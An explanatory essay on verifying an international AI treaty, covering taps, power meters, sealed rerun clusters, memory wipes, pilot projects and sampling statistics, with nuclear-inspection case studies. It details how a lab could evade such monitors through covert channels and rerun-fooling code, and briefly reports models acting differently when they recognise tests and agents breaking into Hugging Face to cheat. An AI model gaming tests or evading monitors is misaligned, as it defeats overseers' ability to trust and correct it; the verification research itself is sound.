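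The tests help authenticate the box but can't fully do so, because a dishonest host could build one that behaves perfectly on test samples and shows green whenever it picks up a secret signal, such as a flicker in the power supply. The three parties never brought the scheme into force, although a Russian weapons laboratory built a prototype and demonstrated it in 2009.

Britain and Norway studied the same problem from 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain played an inspecting state without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The two countries designed their information barrier together, so that neither had to accept a box the other had designed alone. They kept it simple and cheap enough to build many copies. Joint design made it much easier to agree on what the box should do, but it couldn't show that a particular box still matched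 the design after the host had stored it overnight.

Naci Cankaya, who designs verification systems for AI, draws on two American information barriers in his working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. CIVET analyses detector data with jointly written software on hardware simple enough to inspect completely. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform a single operation on a radiation spectrum. The main difficulty in copying them is that anything able to check a modern AI workload would have to be far more complex.

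### Choosing devices by lot

If devices are cheap, the parties can afford to destroy some of them. Suppose B supplies 20 supposedly identical monitors but has secretly altered 5. A's inspectors pick 4 at random and take them home to dismantle. The other 16 go into use. This procedure serves both authentication and certification because the monitors exposed to B's secrets stay in B for good, and A never returns the ones it has opened.

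The chance that all four come from the 15 honest monitors is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17, or about 28 per cent, so the inspectors have a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one altered monitor. If B alters only one, their chance of picking it falls to 20 per cent. But if the parties also draw lots for where each monitor goes, that monitor has only a 1 in 20 chance of going on the cable where B needs it.

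Both sides have to trust the draw, so each could write down a number from 1 to 20 and seal it in an envelope. They then open the envelopes together and add the numbers, subtracting 20 if the total is above 20. As long as one side picked its number at random, the other can't steer the result.

This assumes that the inspectors will recognise an altered monitor when they take it apart. If their laboratory spots only half of the altered monitors it opens, the 72 per cent falls to about 43 per cent, and if it spots one in ten, to about 10 per cent. If the fault is in a chip that the factory put into all 20 monitors, the inspectors are certain to pick an altered one but have no unaltered one to compare it with. Joint random selection therefore works well for seals, cables and simple circuits, but badly for modern processors.

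### Four designs for data centres

Proposals for AI combine these ideas in different ways.

| | Who builds it | Who can inspect it | What leaves the building | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | One side, or both to a joint design | Both, before installation and by random selection | Fingerprints of the traffic | Trust in the tap's chip; the volume of traffic between chips |
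| Power sensors | Either side, from simple parts | Both | Averaged readings | Telling forbidden work from permitted work |
| Jointly secured cluster | Both, or a third country | Both, with joint guards | A pass or fail for each job | Trust in its processors; exact repetition of jobs |
| Glass Perimeter | Each side builds its own electronics | Both inspect the optical parts; each vouches for its own chips | Fingerprints, and verdicts that all the computers agree on | Messages hidden in model output; routes that bypass the cables |

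**Network taps** copy the traffic on a cable, and stock exchanges already use them to monitor trading networks. Sending the inspectors this copy would reveal everything in it, so a tap for AI inspections would send only a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the data that doesn't reveal its contents. B keeps the data and has to produce whichever pieces the inspectors later ask for, which won't match the fingerprint if B has changed them.

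In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the cables to the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to a data centre's upfront cost. Tapping the traffic between chips inside would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and even then he expects the taps to take random samples because there is too much traffic to capture. For a 10-billion-dollar site, that is less than 1 million dollars for the outside cables and 20 to 150 million for the inside traffic. The inside traffic is more informative, because a training run consists largely of chips exchanging results with each other.

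A cruder device could limit traffic instead of recording it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests letting chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, with only a low-bandwidth connection between groups. That connection could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not enough data for the groups to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. The limit would suit data centres that only answer queries, but B would have to do its permitted training elsewhere.

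**Power sensors** are the easiest of the four to certify. A busy chip uses much more electricity than an idle one, so meters on the supply cables show roughly how busy the chips in a hall are. A reading averaged over several minutes reveals little about a model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than a hundred researchers and engineers, treats this coarseness as an advantage in dealings between states.

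But coarse readings also limit what inspectors can learn. If B reported a forbidden training run as serving customers and idle time, its total electricity use would barely change, because real customers would have kept most of those chips busy anyway. The inspectors would have to recognise training from its pattern of power use, which Scher and Thiergart think would be difficult if a state were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful if inspectors can see the code for a while, because the inspectors could then record the meter readings each known job produces.

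Meters are more useful as a check on other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly from the American research institute RAND, proposes using trusted computers to repeat some of the declared jobs, then checking that all the declared work adds up to the total the sensors imply. B could still run some racks from a power supply the meters miss, so inspectors would also have to trace the cables.

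**Jointly secured clusters** are the trusted computers in that plan. A fingerprint proves only that B hasn't changed its records. Somebody still has to check what the records say, and B won't let A's officials read them. Instead, B could load its code, data and model into a small group of machines that both sides guard. The machines would repeat part of the declared job, compare the result with the record and, like an information barrier, report only a pass or fail.

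Harack and colleagues consider putting a cluster of this kind in a neutral place, with simpler verification hardware in each data centre. Cankaya's draft instead puts the clusters inside the host's own buildings, so that secret data doesn't leave even in encrypted form. Cankaya acknowledges that this creates many more places where a leak could happen. B would probably still prefer it, because a neutral country would have to protect the world's most valuable models from every intelligence service, including its own.

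Repeating a job exactly is hard because chips round off numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which may lead a language model to produce a different word. Cankaya argues that B can avoid this by recording the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided and how many requests the chips handled together. When the job is answering queries, he says, only the number of requests handled together changes from moment to moment. Training is harder to repeat because each step uses thousands of chips and the cluster would have only a few.

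### The Glass Perimeter

The system in Cankaya's draft, nicknamed the Glass Perimeter, combines taps and clusters without requiring either side to trust the other's chips. Its central part is an optical splitter. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused so that light entering one comes out of both. A splitter has no electronics and can't run a program. Inspectors who take one to a laboratory have a good chance of noticing any change, so random selection works here. The draft suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can demand one for dismantling at very short notice.

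For a query from a customer, the system would work like this:

1. The answer passes a tap on its way out of B's data centre. A small processor that A trusts computes a fingerprint of the traffic, and B computes the same fingerprint from its own copy.
2. A's processor sends its fingerprint out through a splitter, so B sees exactly what A sees and can check that it contains nothing else.
3. A malicious processor could still send a message by varying the pauses between its signals. B therefore retransmits each fingerprint on a schedule of its own. Another splitter returns a copy to A's processor, which checks that B hasn't altered the fingerprint.
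4. B stores the traffic. Later, A names some fingerprints over a one-way link, and B feeds the matching data, together with the model and settings, into a sealed room in the same building.
5. The room holds at least three small clusters, of which B trusts one, A another and a third party the last. Each repeats the job and checks it against the pact's rules.
6. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves through a splitter. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two governments investigate.

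A lab might also hide a stolen model or the results of forbidden work inside innocent-looking traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to make this harder. The tap overwrites the spare fields in internet traffic that could carry a message. It gets any random numbers it needs from an electronic version of the two-envelope draw, so neither side can put a code into them. It also holds traffic back briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.

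Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that B could still leak some information, mainly through the model's own answers. Repeating a computation doesn't yet always give exactly the same result, and B could use that leeway to choose words that encode a secret. They estimate that 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, B's 50,000 chips would need about 18 days to leak a two-terabyte model. Other leaks are much smaller. If B faked hardware failures at a normal rate and encoded a message in their timing, it could send about one kilobit a day. More exact repetition would shrink the main leak, and they point to recent work that has already achieved exact results under fixed conditions.

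A second limitation is that a tap on the outside cables doesn't stop a forbidden run inside the building, and only makes the resulting model hard to smuggle out. That would be enough if B wanted to use the model elsewhere, but B might keep it in the building and ask it a few valuable questions. A page of text contains about 20 kilobits, so at one kilobit a day B could get a short strategic recommendation out in a few weeks. To rule this out, inspectors would need taps between the chips or some other check on spare computing power.

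The system also depends on data having no other way out of the building. The designers leave this to physical security, with guards and sensors to detect hidden radios, signals in the power lines and people carrying drives in their pockets. B, whose own staff run the building, may find it easier to defeat the guards than the cryptography.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the tap but not yet built the hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas one typical outside cable carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that are fast enough, and Cankaya's team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. At that price, governments interested in a pact should fund the demonstration.

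### Can anyone trust a chip?

The most serious technical objection to this equipment is that no accepted method can prove a chip free of hidden functions. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would have trouble detecting the change. According to Cankaya's draft, arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

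The objection seriously weakens plans that rely on one chip to satisfy everyone. The most developed of these plans uses confidential computing, a set of security features in recent processors that can certify which program is running. AViD Workshop 2026 reports that it requires trust in the chip's designer and in whoever manages its secret keys, and that it gives limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. B's government can get that access to every machine in B. Neither country would therefore trust an American chip in a Chinese data centre, since China would suspect the designer and the United States would suspect the owner.

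Cankaya answers that the Glass Perimeter doesn't need such a chip, because A has to trust only its own processors and B only its own. The splitters let each side check what the other's processors send. A hidden function in A's chip would have to get information past B's checks, and one in B's chip would have to make A's calculation give the wrong result. Either function would have to work every time, because a state that wants to cheat in secret must never be detected.

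This works well for fingerprints, which a small, simple processor can compute, but less well for the sealed room, where someone has to repeat the work of a frontier model. A would need powerful chips there, and if A is the United States, it may not want to put its best ones in China. The draft's solution is to have powerful but untrusted chips do the arithmetic under the control of a small trusted one. The small chip passes on the inputs of a job but not the answer that B claimed. Without that answer, a sabotaged chip can't fake a matching result and has to do the calculation. This only works if the powerful chips can't get the answer from anywhere else, so the guards and the sealed room are again essential.

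Old chips are another option for simple tasks. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple II home computer. Nobody in 1975 could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection more than forty years later, and its circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope. A 6502 could compare two fingerprints, but it is far too slow to read the traffic of a data centre.

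None of these answers helps much if the two sides' chips share a supplier. TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking, so A's and B's supposedly independent clusters might come from the same factory. The small trusted processors matter most here, and both the United States and China can make them at home. Many other countries can't, and would have to choose one of the two to trust.

### The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing

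Two companies are now trying parts of these systems on real machines. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its announcement, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo also works on fingerprinting traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. The announcement gives no results from the pilot.

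Memory wiping is meant to catch computing that B does in secret. A hidden program has to keep its data somewhere, so the inspectors could periodically require B to erase all its memory. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on Amodo's blog, explains how to check this without trusting B's machines. The inspectors send B enough random numbers to fill the entire memory and then ask for them back. If B can return them all, it had no room for anything else.

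Amodo aims to do this in minutes. Its first test reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold dozens of copies of a trillion-parameter model. Cankaya's draft estimates that wiping a group of machines would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their solid-state drives. Keeping the drives outside the racks that need wiping could partly solve this problem. B's chips would then have to fetch their data over a cable that inspectors can tap.

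The startup Lucid Computing is concentrating on attacks. Its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipping two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips between them, inside a government-funded research institute that runs ordinary workloads. The system is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. A separate circuit board starts before the server, checks the server's basic software and signs the power readings. Other equipment monitors the network, and another computer compares all the signals with a list of declared jobs.

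Lucid builds and repairs the system, but the institute decides how to attack it, and Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance. The planned attacks include faking power readings, forging the chips' security certificates, sending data by hidden routes and tampering with the machines. The two agreed before testing to publish the results whatever the outcome. This arrangement is better than most assessments inside AI labs, where the company being assessed still limits what the assessors see.

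The project's description gives targets but no test results. One target is an error of no more than 10 per cent when estimating computing work from power use. On B's declared 5 million chip-days, a 10 per cent error would be half a million chip-days, about a sixth of a forbidden run. B could hide a forbidden run only by spreading it over several declaration periods, but it could claim that a discrepancy of up to half a million chip-days was measurement error. Lucid also relies partly on confidential computing, so its design would need changes before two rival states could use it.

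Lucid says the system isn't ready for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and the hardest part is making sure that so many devices are installed correctly. The company also cites Amodo's review of the field, which rates the security of the machines that repeat jobs, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Attack tests on job repetition had not begun. Lucid hopes to put the main components through such tests within 18 months.

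Other researchers can bring their own equipment to a data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified applicants free access to a test cabinet there if they commit to publishing their results. They can test power, network and physical monitoring, but Lucid doesn't guarantee that the cabinet will contain any AI chips. At both of Lucid's sites, the operator wants the monitoring to work. A harder test would put one team in charge of the building, give it a forbidden job to hide, and let it interfere with the cables, power and guards, as a government colluding with its lab could.

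## Detecting selective disclosure in what a lab declares

Suppose the taps and meters all work, and B hands over 1,000 true job records. B may still have trained a forbidden model and left it out of the records. Nuclear inspectors therefore check whether a declaration is correct, meaning everything in it is true, and complete, meaning it leaves out nothing that the agreement covers.

Inspectors can check correctness by examining the items on the list. To check completeness, they need evidence from outside the list that should match it, such as waste, electricity use or a witness's memory. Completeness has been harder to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but the IAEA's earlier system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In North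 Korea in 1992, though, IAEA inspectors worked out from the material they were shown that the government was holding something back.

### North Korea's hundred grams

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. To use it in a weapon, a state has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves large amounts of radioactive waste. This process is called reprocessing.

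North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992, and on 4 May the country declared its nuclear material. The declaration included a small reactor at Yongbyon and a nearly finished reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Officials said the plant had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, from a few damaged rods. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that they declared about 100 grams of plutonium from that operation, too little for even a crude bomb.

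Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States could tell from the wipes when the plant had purified the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and purifying the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount present shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year and 14 per cent within three years. The wipes pointed to separate rounds of purification in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

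The laboratories also compared the mix of plutonium isotopes, which are forms of the element with different weights. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same mix, but the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and glove boxes differed from its share in the declared plutonium. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the waste and the plutonium were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be more plutonium somewhere from the fuel that produced the waste, as well as more waste from the fuel that produced the declared plutonium.

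None of this showed how much plutonium was missing. The extra fuel would have yielded a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union, but could have yielded several kilograms if it came from the main reactor. Albright, who also drew on information from intelligence agencies, thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for those in the glove boxes.

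Samples of any hidden waste might have settled the matter, and waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix said that separating one kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, so six kilograms would leave 1,200 cubic metres, about half an Olympic swimming pool.

In September 1992 IAEA officials visited a building near the plant that looked like a one-storey military store. Satellite pictures later showed that it had a lower storey, hidden by earth piled around it, and that trenches had once run from the plant to the building. The pictures also showed a second site, laid out like the waste stores at other Soviet-supplied research reactors. Someone had since covered it with earth, planted trees on it and erased the road.

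Blix first asked informally to visit both sites. On 9 February 1993 he requested a special inspection, which the agreement allows when a state's information is not enough for the agency to do its job. The IAEA had never requested one at an undeclared site. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea refused because the sites were military and the agency was using information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore the pictures.

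On 25 February the IAEA's board saw the pictures in a closed session and backed Blix. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended its withdrawal. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. Fischer (1997) recounts in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the Council only invited North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

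When North Korea prepared to empty its reactor in 1994, the IAEA asked to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions. Measuring them could show whether they had been there since the reactor started in 1986, as North Korea claimed. Instead, North Korea unloaded the fuel day and night and offered the agency rods from the storage pond. By then nobody could tell where in the reactor each rod had been, so measuring them could no longer test this claim. Thirty years after the declaration, the IAEA (2022) still could not verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete.

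The inspectors could detect the gap because they could date the plutonium by its radioactive decay and match it chemically to its waste. They couldn't measure the gap without North Korea's help. Computing records have no natural links of this kind, since anyone can write a log today and put last year's date on it. The parties to an AI pact would have to create such links before the work begins.

### What a lab could leave out or swap

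Baker and colleagues divide AI verification in a similar way. For declared work, inspectors check that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that test results are genuine. For undeclared work, they check that all computing at known data centres is accounted for and that there are no hidden ones. Finding hidden data centres takes different methods, but a lab doesn't need a hidden data centre to mislead inspectors.

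| What the lab does | What the inspectors see | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds an untested version of a model | Good results for another version | Fingerprints of every saved version |
| Omits a training run | True records of all the other runs | Unexplained chip time |
| Discards unfavourable test results | True records of the favourable ones | A register of tests, filled in before each test starts |
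| Tests one model and deploys another | A true result for a model that customers don't use | Fingerprints of the model that serves customers |

Everything in the middle column is true, so checking it for errors would reveal nothing.

A lab could easily give customers something different from what inspectors tested. It could retrain the tested model for a few hours, or keep the same model and remove the standing instructions that told it to refuse dangerous requests. Scher and Thiergart would guard against this by running the model in secure hardware that confirms its code and weights (its internal numbers) are the same in testing and in use. This check should also cover the instructions and any filters, because they can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Inspectors could also pick answers that customers received and see whether the tested model reproduces them.

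### The best of 27 models

Companies already report AI test results selectively when the rules let them. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and the ranking influences the press and the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could enter many unreleased variants, see how each scored and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images.

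Picking the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ. The gain therefore depends mainly on σ.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Those figures imply a σ of about 65 and 27 respectively. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5 by the same formula. It also said the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the published model.

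Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena thinks a test should help companies find their best model, which is reasonable for a consumer ranking. Inspectors, however, would be concerned about the rejected versions, because the lab still has them and could use them.

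Arena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that it publishes only the scores of released models. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped the main point, that companies could discard their bad scores unseen. Several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they aren't neutral either.

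Arena agreed to mark a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Singh and colleagues want the site to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

Meta also seems to have swapped models. Its Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but users were puzzled because the version they could use didn't seem that good. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, says Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that in January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that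 the team had used different models for different tests.

Under the testing pact, a lab could use the same trick to get a dangerous model approved. Suppose the model ought to fail but has a one in ten chance of passing any single test by luck. If the lab runs the test 20 times, it has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to show the inspectors. The pact should therefore require B to register every test before it starts, and count a registered test with no result as a failure.

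### Models that recognise tests

Even a lab that reports every result honestly may give inspectors a false picture, because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Safety tests often use artificial situations, such as a password left where the model is bound to find it, and a capable model may notice that the situation is artificial. In January 2026 Apollo Research examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test, according to Anthropic's report on the model.

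Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed when it recognised tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on one.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In 1,000 tests, the lab would see about 2 violations instead of 20. The lab could report them truthfully, and the inspectors would still think the model breaks the rule a tenth as often as it does.

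Dong Ting of Tsinghua University sees this as one reason arms control is only a limited guide for AI, since a missile doesn't change when someone inspects it. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) concludes that checks have to continue after a model's release because a single certificate isn't enough.

For the testing pact, that means checking what the model does for real customers as well as in tests. Inspectors could draw a random sample of past requests and have the answers checked in the sealed room for breaches of the pact's rules. The model answered those requests with no inspector present, so it was less likely to treat them as a test. The sample would still miss behaviour that is rare in ordinary use, such as help with a weapon that few customers ask about, so the pact would need the artificial tests too.

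### Fixing records before anyone knows which will matter

B has the most freedom to choose what to show if it can wait until it has seen the results, so the first step is to make it commit to a record before then. When a job begins, B records the code, data, model, settings and chips, and sends the inspectors a cryptographic commitment (a fingerprint of the record). It sends further commitments at regular intervals while the job runs, and a last one when the job ends.

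Each new commitment can also cover the one before it, which links them in a chain. If B later inserts, removes or reorders a record, the rest of the chain no longer matches the inspectors' copy.

Very short records need extra protection. If a record contains only "pass" or "fail", an inspector could compute the commitment for each word and see which one matches. B can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before computing the commitment, and revealing the number only when it opens the record.

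B also has to send the commitments promptly, because sending them once a month would give it a month to invent a consistent history. If B sends them every few minutes, and a tap on the cable fingerprints the same traffic, it has to prepare the false record while the forbidden job is still running. The chain also preserves the order of events, information the IAEA lost when North Korea unloaded its reactor.

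Dong suggests that tamper-evident records should show which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took. But B can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, so the inspectors have to open some of the records.

### Letting the inspectors choose

The inspectors should choose which records to open, and only after B has committed to all of them. If B chose, it would open only true ones. If B knew the choice before committing, it could prepare those records carefully and falsify the rest.

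Suppose B has committed to N records, of which d are false, and the inspectors open n at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n records from N. Of these, C(N − d, n) contain no false record. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

**1 − C(N − d, n)/C(N, n)**

With 1,000 records, the results are:

| Records opened | 1 false record | 10 false records | 50 false records |
|---|---|---|---|
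| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Opening 100 records will probably expose a lab that falsifies 10, but will probably miss a lab that falsifies a single important record. B would therefore rather describe a forbidden run as one large job than as a hundred small ones.

Inspectors can counter this by sampling chip time instead of records. They pick a chip and a day at random and ask B for the record that covers them. A forbidden run takes 2.9 million of B's 5 million chip-days, so each pick has a 58 per cent chance of landing on it, however few records B uses to describe it. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of five picks will. Opening five of the 1,000 records at random would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including the one false record.

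Most inspections will find nothing wrong, and the inspectors then need to know how much cheating they could have missed. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find no false records is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n. So if 300 checks find no false records, the inspectors can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the records are false. After 10,000 such checks, the limit falls to 0.03 per cent. The limit hardly depends on the total number of records as long as the sample is a small part of them, so a larger data centre doesn't need more checks.

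The 95 per cent means that if 1 per cent or more of the records were false, 300 clean checks in a row would happen at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that B is honest.

Whether that is good enough depends on the pact. If the inspectors sample chip time, 1 per cent of B's total is 50,000 chip-days, far less than the 2.9 million needed for a forbidden run. But a run at the 10^22-operation threshold in MIRI's draft treaty would take only about 290 chip-days on B's chips. The inspectors would need about 52,000 clean checks to bring the limit down that far.

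The calculation also assumes that B opens every record the inspectors choose. B might say that disk failures destroyed 10 of the 300. If the inspectors ignore those 10, B can hide false records by claiming to have lost them. If they count the missing records as false, the limit rises from 1 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. The pact should require inspectors to count missing records as false, which would give B a strong reason to keep backups.

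### Repeating the chosen job

To check whether a record B has opened is true, the inspectors can have the sealed room repeat the job and compare the result with the commitment. The room is too small to repeat a whole training run, but B's commitments divide the run into segments, each starting from one saved copy of the model and ending with the next. The inspectors pick a segment, and the room repeats as much of it as it can.

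A rerun doesn't always expose a false record. If reruns catch a share s of the false records they check, the upper limit on the share of false records after n clean checks is about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. If reruns catch half, 300 clean checks show only that fewer than 2 per cent of the records are false. The chance of exposing at least one of 10 false records with 100 checks falls from 65 to about 40 per cent. These figures assume that each rerun of a false record has an independent chance of exposing it. If B has found a trick that fools every rerun, s is zero and even 10,000 clean checks are no evidence that the records are true.

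B might find such a trick because a rerun shows only that certain inputs produce certain outputs, not why B ran the job. B could have a model answer invented questions and use the answers to train a second model, and the first model's work would look much like answering customers. B could also write a program that does forbidden work alongside its declared work. The program would give the same result in the sealed room as in the data centre, so the rerun would match. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns among the problems researchers still have to solve.

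The best way to estimate s is to try to fool the reruns. One team could prepare a few hundred records, some of them false, and another could try to pick out the false ones. Until someone has done this, inspectors should report the number of clean checks without claiming a particular limit on cheating.

### Reconciling the total

Neither the formula nor the 3/n rule covers records that B never listed. If B committed to 1,000 true records and left out the forbidden run, d is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of finding a false record. The inspectors could open all 1,000 without finding the run.

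The inspectors have to compare the list with what the chips did to detect the omission. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspectors verify the register, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The inspectors can also find a gap by sampling chip time, if they pick a chip and a day for which B has no record.

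B could avoid visible gaps by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took, but rerunning jobs provides a check on this. Suppose reruns in the sealed room show that B's declared jobs need only 70 per cent of the chip time B claimed. B declared 4.7 million chip-days of training and customer service, so 1.41 million of them would be unexplained. Adding the 0.3 million that B declared as idle or under repair gives 1.71 million, well short of the 2.9 million a forbidden run needs. B could fit in the run only if more than 55 per cent of its claimed working time were padding, which even a rough check should reveal.

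B could respond by giving the sealed room deliberately slow code while the data centre runs a faster version that gives the same answers. The rerun would then take as long as B had claimed. To catch this, inspectors need their own estimate of how fast an efficient lab could do the job. Baker and colleagues treat this as another open problem. The estimate would be easier to make if A's engineers, who run similar jobs at home, could see a general description of the work.

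Electricity readings can help inspectors detect a different omission, undeclared chips in a declared building. If B were running 10,000 of them at roughly a kilowatt each, the site would draw about 10 megawatts more than the declared chips could account for. Inspectors still couldn't use the readings to identify a forbidden run disguised as customer service.

Reconciliation therefore works well for large training runs on known sites, but it can't reveal an unfavourable safety test, which may need only 50 chip-days, or 0.001 per cent of B's total. B could run one in an afternoon, dislike the result and never register it. The inspectors can reduce this problem by running the decisive tests themselves, on a model whose fingerprint matches the one in use. They still wouldn't know what B's own engineers had found earlier unless one of those engineers told them.

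## How past concealment by states and their laboratories came to light

Employees have exposed hidden work like this before, sometimes only after many years. In three well-documented cases, a government and its laboratories deceived outsiders together. Iraq built up a nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The Soviet Union used a civilian organisation that made medicines as cover for developing biological weapons. A Moscow laboratory that was supposed to catch athletes using banned drugs protected them, with help from Russia's security service.

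### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Iraq kept reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union at its main nuclear site, the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The fuel contained roughly enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. IAEA inspectors came about twice a year to check that the fuel was still there. On routine visits they could go only to agreed points in the buildings Iraq had declared, not to the dozens of other buildings at Tuwaitha.

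In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's nearly finished reactor at Tuwaitha, and Iraq then began a secret programme to enrich uranium. The programme relied mainly on calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people abroad were looking for them. Iraq did much of the research at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones inspectors visited, and built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Saddam Hussein's inner circle and the heads of the atomic energy commission knew the whole plan, and thousands of employees knew parts of it. David Kay, who led several inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, wrote that Iraqi escorts had kept earlier inspectors to routes that avoided the secret buildings.

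Iraq also influenced which inspectors came. Roger Richter, an American who resigned from the IAEA in 1981, told the US Senate that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had worked in Iraq since 1976. Their nationality may have made them less inquisitive, but their narrow remit probably mattered more, since an American would have seen the same rooms. Iraq also received relatively few visits, as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *Controlling the Bomb*. The IAEA planned its visits around how much nuclear material a country had, and the foundation wanted it to consider each government's record too.

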